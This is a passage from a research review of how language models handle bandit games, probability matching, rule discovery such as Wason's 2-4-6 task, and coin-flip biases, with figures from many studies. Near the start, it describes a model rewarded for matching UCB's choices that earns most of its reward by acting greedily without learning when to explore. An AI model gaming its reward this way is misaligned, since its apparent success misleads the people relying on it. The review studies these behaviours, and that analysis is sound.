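| Model trained on worked UCB examples | 1.05 | 81.3% | 95.5% | 6.2% |
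| Model rewarded for agreeing with UCB | 1.05 | 85.7% | 97.0% | 9.4% |

All the trained models earned more than the original model, but in a few games they stopped choosing the best option, which the original model never did. The numbers are small, since 9.4% of 64 games is only six. The comparison with the original model is more convincing than the one with UCB, which stopped choosing the best option in three games.

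The model rewarded for agreeing with UCB reveals one way this can happen. In its written reasoning, it usually used a slightly different exploration bonus:

C × √(log(n + 1) / n)

The original bonus contains t, which grows every round, so a neglected option is eventually chosen again. With C at 0.5, an option tried once has a bonus of 0.99 after 50 rounds and 1.19 after 300. In the model's version the bonus depends only on n, so it stays at 0.42 until the model chooses that option again. A single unlucky payoff can therefore stop the model from ever returning to the best option.

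Chen and colleagues explain that UCB mostly makes greedy choices once it has enough evidence. A model rewarded for matching UCB's choices can therefore earn most of the reward by learning to be greedy, without learning when to explore. This strategy may suit someone who plays many games and cares about the average, but it is riskier for someone who plays once.

### Is there any matching under reward?

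*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 chose between two planets, X and Y, answering with a single token. Planet X gave a reward 75% of the time and planet Y 25%. Each model played 200 games of 100 rounds under each of four decoding settings.

A player who matched the payoff rates would choose X 75% of the time and collect about 62.5 payouts per game, compared with 75 for a player who always chose X. At a temperature of 0, the models were close to maximising, choosing X in 95% to 98% of rounds. A higher temperature could hide this tendency. At a temperature of 2, Gemini chose X only 65% of the time.

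However, the better planet was always X, and the models almost always chose X in the first round, so a model that simply repeated its first choice would have scored just as well. Making Y the better planet in half the games would have distinguished learning from repetition.

In a second condition, both planets gave a reward 25% of the time. Every split between them has the same average reward, so this condition can reveal habits but not whether a model maximises. People in an earlier study chose the two planets 49% and 51% of the time on average. At a temperature of 1 and a top-p threshold of 0.5, DeepSeek also averaged 50% for each, but its share for a planet had a standard deviation of 45 percentage points between games, compared with 18 for people. The largest possible standard deviation is about 50, which would mean choosing one planet throughout every game. DeepSeek's average was even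 because it chose X almost every time in some games and Y almost every time in others.

At a temperature of 0, the three models chose the same planet for at least 80% of the rounds in 90% to 97% of games. After a round with no payoff, they switched 3% to 9% of the time. If they had just repeated their first choice, they would have ended up on X in nearly every game, so the payoffs apparently influenced which planet they settled on.

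Wang and colleagues explain this with a standard learning formula in which a planet's estimated value V moves towards each new payoff r:

V ← V + A(r − V)

A is the learning rate. The researchers combined this with the same consistency parameter that Ge and colleagues fitted to choices between gambles. The fitted learning rates were low, and the consistency was close to 5, the highest value allowed. But a consistency of 5 is too low to explain the behaviour. If one planet has an estimated value of 0.25 and the other 0, a player with that consistency chooses the better one only 78% of the time. Either the models' true consistency was much higher, or they also tended to repeat their own actions, which would be frequency bias again. The researchers suggest adding such a tendency to the formula.

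### Following the last winner

The results from two smaller models look much more like matching. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025) compared GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash with 110 people in games of 100 rounds. After every choice, players saw their payoff and what the other option would have paid.

In one game, option A always paid 0, while option B paid 1 with 90% probability and lost 10 otherwise. B loses 0.1 per round on average, so always choosing A is best. People chose B 71% of the time. GPT-4o mini, given the full history in each prompt, chose B 90% of the time, exactly as often as B gave the better payoff.

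In 98% of rounds, GPT-4o mini chose whichever option had given the higher reward in the previous round. This looks like probability matching because copying the last outcome reproduces the outcome frequencies without any counting.

In another game, each round had equal chances of A paying 6 and B paying 0, or A paying 0 and B paying 9. Always choosing B earns 4.5 per round on average. When the two models played this game as a conversation, they chose the option that had paid in the previous round 100% of the time. They therefore chose B in only 50% to 51% of rounds, a strategy that earns 3.75 per round on average. People did better, choosing B 65% of the time.

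Across all four games in the study, the models' choices agreed with the last winner 78% to 91% of the time, compared with 67% for people. But when GPT-4o mini played as a conversation, win-stay, lose-shift described its choices better, matching 88% of them, compared with 78% for the last-winner rule. Unlike following the last winner, win-stay, lose-shift ignores what the other option would have paid.

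On average, both the models and people gave rare events too little weight, but they reacted differently after one occurred. The models responded strongly in the next round and then behaved almost as if the event had not happened. People were most likely to neglect a rare event three rounds after it occurred, and then gradually became more sensitive to it. Horowitz and Plonsky link the human pattern to a search for regularities in the sequence.

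In Wang and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the models rarely switched after a failure. A difference in feedback could explain this. Horowitz and Plonsky's players could see when the other option would have given a larger reward, but in Wang and colleagues' experiment, a player who found nothing on planet X didn't see what planet Y would have given. The two studies also used different models, so giving the same model both kinds of feedback would be a better test.

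Earlier work had already separated how often an option wins from how much it pays. In *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral on options first shown in fixed pairs or groups of three, and then in new combinations. In one of the five tasks, a player who maximised payoffs would half the time choose the option that had won more often in its original pair. The models did so in 58% of choices, and in 72% when the prompt stated which option had paid more in each earlier round.

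These comparisons raised accuracy on the original groups from 75% to 82% but lowered it on the new combinations from 77% to 73%. They emphasised which option had won each round over the size of the payoffs. A model can therefore maximise the number of rounds it wins without maximising its earnings.

### Comparisons with people

In other experiments, models have outperformed people. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with 360 people, 120 in each of three psychological tests. The models were GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers reworded the tests and changed the payoffs in case the originals were in the models' training data.

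In the Iowa Gambling Task, players repeatedly drew cards from four decks. Two decks offered larger immediate rewards but worse long-term payoffs than the other two. All five models chose the decks with better long-term payoffs more often than people did. When a learning formula was fitted to the choices, all five models also had higher choice consistency than people.

The two good decks had the same long-term payoff, so favouring one did not lower the average payoff. In the last ten rounds, people chose the two about equally often, whereas every model favoured one. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini preferred the deck with rarer penalties, while o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 preferred the one with smaller, more frequent penalties.

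The Cambridge Gambling Task is closer to the 70/30 coin. Players saw ten red and blue boxes, guessed whether a red or a blue box hid a coin, and chose how much to bet. With six red boxes and four blue, always guessing red is right 60% of the time and matching is right 52%. All five models chose the majority colour almost every time. People did so less consistently, especially when the split was close to even.

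Scores depended on the size of the bet as well as the guess, so a score alone cannot show whether a player maximised its chance of being right. Gemini almost always chose the majority colour but usually bet less than 30% of its points, and it scored lower than people. GPT-4o scored about the same as people, and the other three models scored higher. People raised their bets when the odds improved, while o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet about 90% whatever the odds.

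Li and colleagues' Iowa results seem to conflict with Horowitz and Plonsky's, because their fitted formula suggests that the models relied more than people did on accumulated outcomes, not just the last one. The choice of models may partly explain this. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are larger than GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and two of Li and colleagues' other models were trained to reason. The games and the feedback also differed, so the studies do not show in general that models learn from rewards better or worse than people.

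### Reasoning and the search for evidence

Written reasoning appears to help models use evidence more than it helps them find it. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, tested this with a game that separated finding evidence from using it. One of four buttons produced a red light 90% of the time, and the others 50%. Players pressed buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then said which one they thought was biased. Only this final answer counted towards their success.

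An optimal player would find the biased button in 67.8% of games. The 46 people in the analysis found it in about 61%, and GPT-5 mini, one of the best models, did about as well. To explain each player's shortfall, the researchers gave the player's evidence to an ideal judge. If the judge also fell short of the optimal rate, that part of the shortfall was due to poor evidence. The rest was due to the player's poor use of the evidence.

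Across eight models tested with both low and high reasoning effort, more reasoning cut the loss from poor use of evidence by 10.9 percentage points, but cut the loss from gathering poor evidence by only 3.0 points. With more reasoning, several models used their evidence at least as well as people did, but every model gathered worse evidence than people.

The best strategy in this game is to keep testing the button most likely to be biased, which is what a greedy player would do, so greediness does not explain this shortfall. With low reasoning effort, GPT-5 chose which button to test almost independently of what it had already seen. After 15 rounds, its final answer had on average a 52% chance of being right given the evidence it had gathered, compared with 80% with high effort.

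## Finding the rule behind a sequence

In most of the tasks so far, the outcomes were independent, so the best a model could do was estimate how likely each one was. Other sequences follow a rule. In 001001001, a third of the symbols are ones, but anyone who notices that 001 repeats knows that the next three symbols are 0, 0 and 1.

The table compares four ways of predicting those symbols. Each figure is the probability a method gave the correct symbol, which is then added to the sequence before the next prediction.

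| Predictor | First symbol (0) | Second symbol (0) | Third symbol (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency in the whole sequence | 67% | 70% | 27% |
| Frequency after the latest symbol | 100% | 50% | 43% |
| Frequency after the latest two symbols | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The rule "repeat 001" | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The frequency counter would give the right probabilities for a long random sequence with one-third ones, but it misses the only regularity in 001001001. The predictor in the third row does as well as the rule without representing it, by looking up what followed the same two symbols earlier. Attention circuits that match runs of tokens can do this, so a model that continues the sequence correctly may not have found a rule.

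A rule that keeps producing new combinations makes it possible to distinguish finding the rule from matching recent symbols. In 01 001 0001, the run of zeros grows by one each time, so the next run should have four. After three of those zeros, the rule gives another 0, but a predictor that matches the latest three symbols predicts 1, because the only earlier 000 was followed by 1.

### From random-looking flips to repetition

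In *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2024), Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues studied how a model moves from one kind of prediction to the other. They asked the model for 1,000 samples that might come from a fair coin or from a non-random algorithm, and started its answer with a repeating pattern, such as heads, tails, tails. They varied how many flips the model saw, up to about 40.

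The score is the total probability, calculated from the model's token probabilities, of all six-flip continuations that keep the pattern going. Only 3 of the 64 possible continuations keep it going, one for each point at which a three-flip pattern can start, so random flips would score about 5%.

With little context, OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct-0914 continued the patterns with random-looking flips. With more context, it repeated the pattern, and its score rose abruptly to almost 100%. In the paper's opening example, the output looks random after 001001 but repeats without variation after 001001001001.

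An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, changed more smoothly on longer patterns and never became as certain. Bigelow and colleagues did not investigate why. The model did change abruptly in a second task, where it had to classify the flips as coming from a random process or a non-random algorithm. It answered "random" with high confidence for short sequences, then switched to "non-random", also with high confidence, past a length that depended on the pattern. Tulu 2, a tuned open model with 70 billion weights, gave similar judgements.

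The random-looking flips had a structure of their own. When the prompt stated a probability of tails, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4 roughly followed it, but the shares varied less between sequences than they would for a real coin. In text-davinci-003's sequences, long runs of one outcome were also too rare. People make the same mistake when they invent coin flips. Bigelow and colleagues partly reproduced both effects with a formula that uses only the latest five flips:

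P(tails) = 2p − (share of tails in the latest five flips)

Here p is the stated probability, and the formula limits the result to between 0 and 1. For a fair coin, the formula lowers the probability of another tail to 20% after four tails in the last five flips. At a stated probability of exactly 50%, asking the newer models for random flips led them to follow a rule, and most of their output simply alternated between heads and tails. This pattern did not dominate at 49% or 51%.

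### Selecting one hypothesis or averaging several

Bigelow and colleagues explain the abrupt change as a choice between hypotheses. They borrow a measure from research on how people judge randomness:

randomness = log P(sequence | random) − log P(sequence | non-random)

A fair coin produces any particular sequence of n flips with probability 2⁻ⁿ. For the non-random case, the measure uses 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sequence. In base-2 logarithms, the randomness is therefore K − n. The program for a repeating pattern hardly grows as the sequence gets longer, so if K is about 10, the rule becomes a better explanation than chance after about 10 flips.

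A predictor can average the predictions of these hypotheses, weighting each by the probability of its hypothesis (Bayesian model averaging), or use only the most probable hypothesis (Bayesian model selection). Bigelow and colleagues argue that the sharp curves suggest selection, because predictions would change gradually under averaging but suddenly under selection.

That argument depends on how fast the evidence builds up. Suppose a predictor starts by assigning a 1 in 1,000 chance to the rule that the sequence repeats 001, and otherwise expects fair coin flips. Each symbol that fits the rule doubles the odds of the rule.

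| Symbols seen | Probability of the rule | Next symbol, averaging | Next symbol, selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6% | 53% | 50% |
| 9 | 34% | 67% | 50% |
| 12 | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| 15 | 97% | 99% | 100% |

Averaging the random and repeating explanations also takes the prediction from near chance to near certainty within about nine symbols. A steep curve is good evidence that a model compares the two explanations, or behaves as if it did, but weak evidence that it picks one and drops the other. A circuit that matches the latest few tokens could also produce a steep curve if it needs several matches before its signal outweighs the random-looking flips.

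Bigelow and colleagues also point out that researchers usually average results over many prompts. If the switch comes after 8 flips in one prompt and after 20 in another, the average rises smoothly even though no single prompt's curve does.

### Copying patterns and tracking a weatherman

Researchers disagree about how well models continue patterns in general. Zaroukian cites *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines*, a 2023 paper by Mirchandani and colleagues, as an example of the view that this is a strength. Her own earlier experiments, which led to the 70/30 study of GPT-4o mini, gave less favourable results.

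*Large Language Models for Tracking Reliability of Information Sources* (Zaroukian, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and BLOOM, an open model from 2022, on prompts that each contained 30 days of invented forecasts. On each day, a weatherman predicted sun or rain, and the text stated whether he was correct. The models had to complete the sentence for day 31. The study used six patterns, three of which changed on day 16.

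*Developing a Framework to Evaluate Credibility Tracking in Large Language Models* (Chandrasekaran, Zaroukian and colleagues, 2024) gives BLOOM's results, with 20 answers per pattern:

| Most recent pattern | Correct forecasts in the history, days 16–30 | Correct forecasts in BLOOM's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny every day, always forecast correctly | 100% | 100% |
| Sunny every day, always forecast as rain (changed on day 16) | 0% | 0% |
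| Sunny every day, half the forecasts correct | 50% | 85% |
| Rainy every day, half the forecasts correct (changed on day 16) | 50% | 10% |
| Mixed weather, two-thirds of forecasts correct | 67% | 35% |
| Mixed weather, one-third of forecasts correct (changed on day 16) | 33% | 20% |

BLOOM continued the first two patterns perfectly, but it could have done so by copying the previous day's sentence. It did worse on the other four. In her later paper, Zaroukian notes that the models in this line of work tended to favour common tokens, often the most recent ones, and even reported patterns that did not exist.

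BLOOM's answers in the third and fourth rows may have followed the rule that connects forecast and outcome, even though they got the frequency of forecasts wrong. When the weather is always sunny, a forecast of sun is always correct and a forecast of rain is always wrong. A model that learned this rule but favoured the word "sunny" would write too many correct forecasts, as BLOOM did. When the weather is always rainy, the same preference would produce too few correct forecasts, which also matches BLOOM's results. Chandrasekaran and colleagues do report that BLOOM overproduced "sunny".

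Their score cannot show this, because it compares only the percentages of correct forecasts. It divides each difference by the largest possible one and averages the six results. A score of 0 is perfect, and BLOOM scored 0.36. The score is also based on the assumption that people would match the frequencies, although the studies tested no people. In the fifth row, a maximiser would always answer that the forecast was correct and get a penalty of 0.49, slightly worse than BLOOM's 0.48.

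Chandrasekaran and colleagues then changed the wording. Asking what the weatherman "likely" or "probably" said improved the score, while "most likely" worsened it more than any other change they tried. But repeating the original experiment with the same model and inputs moved the score from 0.36 to 0.44, so small differences between wordings may be noise.

A forecast for day 31 also cannot show whether a model noticed the change on day 16, because a model that ignored the first 15 days would give the same answer. Chandrasekaran and Zaroukian, in *Understanding the Limitations of Large Language Models in Credibility-Tracking Tasks*, therefore removed day 7 or day 22 from the history and asked BLOOM to fill it in. With the basic wording, BLOOM answered "sunny" every time, even for day 22 when every other forecast from day 16 onwards was for rain, so it cannot simply have been copying the latest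 tokens. Wording that included "likely" or "probably", which had helped with day 31, made the scores for day 7 worse. Leaving day 7 in the history, so that BLOOM only had to look it up, did not help either.

The two views of pattern completion partly concern different tasks. The coin patterns of Bigelow and colleagues repeat exactly, without noise, and the answer depends on the last few tokens. In the weather histories, only two words in each pair of otherwise identical sentences are informative, and the pattern can change halfway. Two of the six weather patterns are random apart from their frequencies, so they contain no rule that could determine day 31. BLOOM is also several years old, so its failures are weak evidence of what current models can do.

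### Does in-context learning recover an algorithm?

An algorithm for copying should work on any tokens. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) tested this with sequences of randomly chosen tokens, which a model is very unlikely to have seen in training. The researchers ran 1,000 examples of each task on the Pythia models and several versions of Llama 3, and counted an answer as correct if the model gave the right token the highest probability.

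In the simplest task, the prompt contained a run of ten tokens followed by a target, then ten unrelated tokens, then the run again. The model had to produce the target. A harder version inserted ten random tokens into each copy of the run. In a third task, each example listed four words and then repeated one of them, always from the same position. The model had to do the same with four new words.

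| Task | Pythia-160M | Pythia-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue a repeated run | 52% | 100% | 100% |
| Continue a run with random tokens inserted | 9% | 71% | 94% |
| Repeat the first of four words | 21% | 78% | 88% |
| Repeat the second word | 3% | 22% | 40% |
| Repeat the third word | 2% | 30% | 34% |
| Repeat the last word | 16% | 90% | 99% |

The result in the first row rules out pure memorisation. The results for word positions are hard to reconcile with a general rule, because "repeat the word in position two" is no more complicated than "repeat the word in position four". Picking one of the four words at random would be correct 25% of the time, so Pythia-12B showed no sign of having learned the rule for the second word.

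Even with the inserted tokens, the token just before the target was the same in both copies, so a circuit that matched only that token could still have found the answer. The inserted tokens broke up longer matches, so the drop in accuracy suggests that the models rely on those too.

Niu and colleagues also found that models copied rare tokens less accurately than common ones. They estimated how common a token was from its place in the vocabulary list, since the usual method for building these lists adds frequent tokens first. The correlation between a token's place in the list and copying accuracy was −0.76 for Pythia-12B. The accuracy gap shrank early in training but did not disappear.

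They conclude that in-context learning is neither memorisation nor a symbolic algorithm, meaning a procedure that works the same way whatever symbols it receives. The evidence from rare tokens is inconclusive because models have had little training on them and may represent them poorly, in which case even an exact copying procedure would make mistakes. The uneven results across word positions are stronger evidence, since all four versions of that task used the same kinds of words. But these results come from fairly small models that answered without written reasoning. Written reasoning could have let a model name the position before choosing the word.

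### The 2-4-6 task

So far the models have only received sequences. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason let people choose their own evidence. He told them that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to find it by proposing other triples. He then told them whether each triple fitted. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order, but many participants began with a narrower guess, such as even numbers that rise by two.

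Triples like 8, 10, 12 fit both rules, so they always get a "yes" and cannot reveal the mistake. Testing 1, 2, 3 can reveal it, because that triple gets a "yes" even though it breaks the narrower rule. Of Wason's 29 participants, 6 stated the correct rule at their first attempt and 21 eventually found it. Among those who were right first time, 64% of the tests did not fit their current guess, compared with 19% among the rest.

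Testing triples that fit one's guess can be useful, although psychologists named the preference for such tests confirmation bias. If someone guesses "increasing numbers" and the real rule is "even numbers that rise by two", every triple that doesn't fit the guess gets a "no", as the person expects. Only a triple that fits the guess, such as 1, 2, 3, can reveal the error. Triples that don't fit the guess are necessary when the guess is narrower than the rule, and the example 2, 4, 6 encourages such narrow guesses.

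In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave language models a version of the task with new rules, such as "all odd" or "the middle number is the largest". The starting triple always fitted four rules, one of which was the hidden rule. In each of up to 45 rounds, the model guessed the rule, proposed a triple and learned whether the triple fitted the hidden rule. It succeeded if another language model judged any of its guesses correct. The researchers also had a language model turn each guess into a short program, which they ran to check whether the next triple fitted the guess.

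Each of the 11 set-ups played 80 games. Success rates ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B without written reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every set-up used more confirming tests than disconfirming ones, which made up 12% to 42% of the total. GPT-4o succeeded in 11% of games, with an average of zero turns before success. It therefore succeeded only when its first guess was right, and never found the rule through its 45 rounds of testing.

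*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) used words instead of numbers. A model might see "pocketed bat, skimmer, tarsius glis", which suggests vertebrates, when the hidden rule is "animals". On each turn, it could either make a final guess or propose three items, giving its current hypothesis and its reason for choosing them. The game lasted up to 20 turns, and an incorrect final guess did not end it. A second copy of the same model judged the answers.

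Across 100 games, GPT-5.2-Chat succeeded 75% of the time and GPT-OSS-120B 68%. The best model without reasoning training, DeepSeek-V3.1, reached 41%. Two small reasoning models, GPT-5 Nano (12%) and Qwen3.5-9B (21%), did worse than every model without reasoning training. GPT-5.2-Chat used disconfirming tests 73% of the time, compared with 18% to 34% for the models without reasoning training. Among the 12 models, those that used such tests more often also succeeded more often.

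The judges made mistakes, and some judges were much less reliable than others. Bertolazzi and colleagues compared a sample of the judges' answers with a person's and found that these errors had little effect on whether a game succeeded, whereas the share of confirming tests had a large effect.

### What reasoning changes

The second study seems to show that reasoning helps models by making them test their hypotheses properly. The first study tests this better, because Jhaveri and colleagues ran the same three Qwen3 models with and without written reasoning.

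| Model | Success without reasoning | Success with reasoning | Disconfirming tests without reasoning | Disconfirming tests with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 21% | 26% | 13% |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 34% | 42% | 16% |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 41% | 33% | 12% |

With reasoning, all three models found more rules, even though they tried to disprove their guesses less often. Reasoning must therefore have helped in another way, perhaps by producing better guesses or by helping the models learn more from each answer. Across models, those that tried to disprove their guesses more often still tended to find more rules, but a more capable model could be better at both without one causing the other.

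Bertolazzi and colleagues' results also show that rejecting a wrong hypothesis is not enough to find the rule, since the model still has to think of a better one. GPT-OSS-20B's tests proved its current hypothesis wrong 59% of the time, the highest rate of any model, but two other models found more rules.

In failed games, the models often moved towards hypotheses that only partly overlapped with the rule. Some guessed rules about spelling, such as "all items start with the letter a". GPT-5.2-Chat made at least one such guess in 92% of its failed games, and for most models these guesses were significantly more common in failed games than in successful ones. They resemble the nonexistent patterns in the weather studies. But failed games run to the turn limit, so a model has more chances to make such a guess, and it may start looking at spelling only after it has run out of better ideas.

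### Prompts and training against confirmation bias

Jhaveri and colleagues tried two remedies that psychologists had developed for people. In the first, Think-in-Opposites, they told the model to pick a property of its previous triple and build a new triple with the opposite property. After 2, 4, 6, for instance, it might try 6, 4, 2, which reverses the order. In the second, Dual-Goal, they asked the model to find two rules, one for "DAX" triples, which fitted the hidden rule, and one for "MED" triples, which were all the rest. The model received one of these labels instead of "yes" or "no", so even a triple that didn't fit the hidden rule was an example of a rule it was looking for.

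The abstract reports that average success rose from 42% to 56%, which matches the results for the six set-ups with reasoning, where it rose to 55% with Think-in-Opposites and 57% with Dual-Goal. In the five set-ups without reasoning, average success rose from 19% to 25% with Think-in-Opposites but fell to 13% with Dual-Goal, and how often the models tried to disprove their guesses did not change significantly. Telling a model to look for counterexamples apparently helps most when it can work out what a counterexample would be.

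The researchers then trained Qwen3 models to behave this way without the instruction. They recorded a model's reasoning and proposed triples as it played with the Think-in-Opposites prompt, then fine-tuned a model on 72,000 of these turns paired with the ordinary prompt. A model trained on its own turns did about as well as it had with the Think-in-Opposites prompt. Training Qwen3-8B on turns from Qwen3-32B produced the largest gain, almost tripling the smaller model's success and more than doubling its ratio of disconfirming to confirming tests.

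Some of the improvement carried over to a task with no numbers, in which a model had to find out which objects switched on a machine, although the special prompt still worked better there. It also carried over to competition mathematics. When told that its answer was wrong and given up to five more attempts, the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B solved 60% of the problems in AIME 2025, compared with 33% for the original. Qwen3-32B's gain, from 73% to 80%, could have been chance. The fine-tuned models were compared with models that had no extra training, so some of the improvement may come from practice at long reasoning rather than a greater tendency to question an answer.

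### Stating a rule and continuing by it

The coin patterns and the 2-4-6 games measure different abilities. A model can continue 001001001 by matching earlier tokens, even if it cannot describe the pattern, but it has to put the rule into words to win a 2-4-6 game.

Correct continuations are weak evidence about which rule a model has found, because different rules often produce the same next symbol. "Even numbers that rise by two" and "add the first number to the last" both continue 2, 4, 6 with 8. Because the first number is 2, both rules also give 10, 12 and so on, and even a long continuation cannot distinguish them. A different starting triple would distinguish them, which is why Wason's task lets people choose their own tests.

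Stating the rule correctly does not guarantee a correct continuation either. GPT-4o, for example, could describe a 70/30 distribution accurately and still choose the more likely option every time. Bigelow and colleagues' second task falls between stating the rule and continuing the sequence, since a model can answer that a sequence is non-random without knowing the pattern.

A better test would prompt one model to continue 01 001 0001 in one conversation and to give the rule in another. Researchers could turn that rule into a program, as Jhaveri and colleagues did, and compare the program's output with the model's continuation. Running the same test on a list of independent 70/30 flips would show whether a model that produces a rule for a nonexistent pattern also uses it to predict the next flip. If the model's probability for the more common outcome stays near 70% whatever rule it gives,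 it isn't using the rule to predict.

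## Which biases are shared and which belong to one model

A bias belongs to one model if it persists when the frequencies in the prompt change and differs between models given the same prompt and decoding settings. If it doesn't persist, the model may just be following the prompt. Suppose models A and B each see lists with 30%, 50% and 70% heads. If A predicts heads 45%, 65% and 85% of the time while B matches the lists, A has a 15-point bias towards heads that B lacks. If both predicted 45%, 65% and 85%, the cause would more likely be something they share, such as similar training text.

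### The first flip

In *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (2024, since revised), Van Koevering and Kleinberg compared six tuned models from 2023 and 2024. They asked each model to flip one fair coin or 20, at temperatures from 0 to 1.5. The prompts contained no earlier flips, so there were no frequencies to follow. The table shows how often the only flip, or the first of 20, was heads.

| Model | One flip, T = 0 | One flip, T = 1 | One flip, T = 1.5 | First of 20, T = 0 | First of 20, T = 1 | First of 20, T = 1.5 |
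|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 100% | 79% | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 90% | 86% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 89% | 80% | 98% | 89% | 89% |
| Llama 3 70B | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 81% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81% | 81% | 74% | 96% | 94% | no figure |

Every model favoured heads, as people do in about 80% of the sequences they invent. The models therefore share the direction of the bias and differ only in its size.

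Raising the temperature weakened the bias but did not remove it. GPT-4's fall from 89% to 80% on single flips matches what the temperature formula predicts for two outcomes, and Qwen's fall from 81% to 74% is close to the predicted 72%. The models' underlying preferences seem to have stayed the same, while the higher temperature made the sampled answers more even. GPT-4's 65% at a temperature of 0 does not fit, since every answer should then have been the same. Van Koevering and Kleinberg warn that hosted models can vary for reasons outside the user's control.

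The order of the options produced clearer differences between models. The prompt named both outcomes, with either heads or tails first, and asked for 20 flips. The models ran at a temperature of 1.5. The figures for people come from earlier research.

| Who produced the sequence | Began with heads when the prompt put heads first | Began with heads when the prompt put tails first |
|---|---|---|
| People | 87% | 67% |
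| GPT-3.5 | 76% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61% | 58% |
| GPT-4 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 79% | 94% |
| Llama 3 70B | 50% | 80% |
| Qwen 7B | 47% | 91% |

People tend to favour whichever outcome is mentioned first, and so did GPT-3.5. Qwen, Llama 3 and Gemma favoured the one mentioned second. Averaging the results from both orders separates a preference for a word from a preference for a position. GPT-4 began with heads 87% of the time on average, and this rate hardly changed with the order. Qwen averaged 69%, but its rate differed by 44 percentage points between the two orders. A study that used only one order would have found either no bias towards heads in Qwen or a very large one, depending on which order it used.

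The smaller differences in this table may be due to chance. At a temperature of 1.5, between 18% and 81% of replies in the main experiment were unusable, depending on the model, because they contained refusals, instructions or gibberish.

### Too much alternation

A fair coin switches between heads and tails half the time, or 3.5 times on average in eight flips. Most of the models switched about five times, or roughly 70% of the time, even at high temperatures. People switch about 60% of the time. Most of the models also avoided long runs. GPT-3.5 was the exception, sometimes producing five or more identical flips in a row.

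Van Koevering and Kleinberg measured how predictable the sequences were by fitting a regression that predicted each flip from the seven before it. Its mean squared error is 0.25 for a fair coin, because the best prediction is always 0.5. Earlier research had reached an error slightly above 0.24 for sequences written by people. Llama 3's sequences were much easier to predict, with an error of 0.149, while Llama 3.1's had an error of 0.248.

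The researchers also put short histories of flips in the prompt and estimated the token probability of heads on the next flip. Changing the history changes the frequencies, so these estimates are relevant to the first of the two tests for a model-specific bias.

| Flips in the prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 3 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 100% | 62.5% | 60.7% |
| Heads | 36.6% | 0.1% | 49.3% | 61.5% |
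| Tails | 60.5% | 99.6% | 44.6% | 51.0% |
| Four heads | 57.1% | 0.1% | 74.4% | 74.4% |
| Four tails | 53.0% | 100% | 54.7% | 47.3% |

After four heads, GPT-4 gave heads almost no probability, while both Llama models gave it 74%. GPT-4 predicted a switch whether the history was all heads or all tails, which is the opposite of following the frequencies. The Llama models moved towards the outcome they had seen, but they also leaned towards heads. If a model had no bias towards either word, its probabilities of heads after four heads and after four tails would add up to 100%. GPT-4's do, but Llama 3's add up to 129% and Llama 3.1's to 122%.

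GPT-4's near-certainty also varies. When it wrote lists of 20 flips separated by spaces, at a temperature of 1, it switched only 68% of the time.

### What might cause the alternation

Output format affects the switching rate much more in some models than in others. Van Koevering and Kleinberg asked for coin flips separated by spaces, separated by commas, written as full words, or run together as in HTHT, with 100 sequences for each format. Running the letters together cut the switching rate from 65% to 38% in the 8-billion-weight versions of both Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, so they went from switching too often to switching too rarely. GPT-4's rate fell only from 68% to 60%. The bias towards switching therefore depends on separators in these Llama models but not in GPT-4.

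One possible reason is that a tokenizer can pack several flips into one token, such as HT. In one experiment, Llama 3.1 produced such tokens at 24.6% of steps and Llama 3 at 0.5%. When the researchers blocked these tokens in Llama 3.1, the switching rate barely changed (62.4% to 64.0%), which they took as evidence against this explanation. However, the prompt in this test had already stopped the model from producing such tokens, which made up 0% of its output with and without the block, so it is still unknown whether they affect the switching rate.

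Coin flips in training text seem unlikely to explain why models alternate between heads and tails. Van Koevering and Kleinberg searched more than two million documents for runs of at least ten H's and T's. They found 13 genuine examples on a statistics forum, with 161 flips in total, and almost nothing elsewhere. In six large collections of training text, most strings of H's and T's came from computer code, and an H followed another H 62% to 81% of the time. A model that copied those pair frequencies would repeat heads too often.

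This makes simple copying unlikely, but it does not rule out learning from examples. The search covered only sequences written as letters, so it would have missed "heads, tails, heads" in a textbook. It also did not cover the private data that developers use for tuning. The few genuine sequences also switched 58% of the time, much as people do.

The researchers described the random sequence in eight ways, for example as a random walk, a string of bits or an odd-or-even die roll, and all six models they tested alternated too often in every version. The models alternated most when assigning patients to treatment or control, up to 80% of the time in Llama 3.1, but two-valued sequences in the medical passages the researchers searched switched only 33% of the time. The researchers suggest that descriptions of balanced trials, such as "every other patient", influence the models more than actual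 sequences do. That would explain why the alternation is so general, but they did not test it directly.

### Fixed habits and continued patterns

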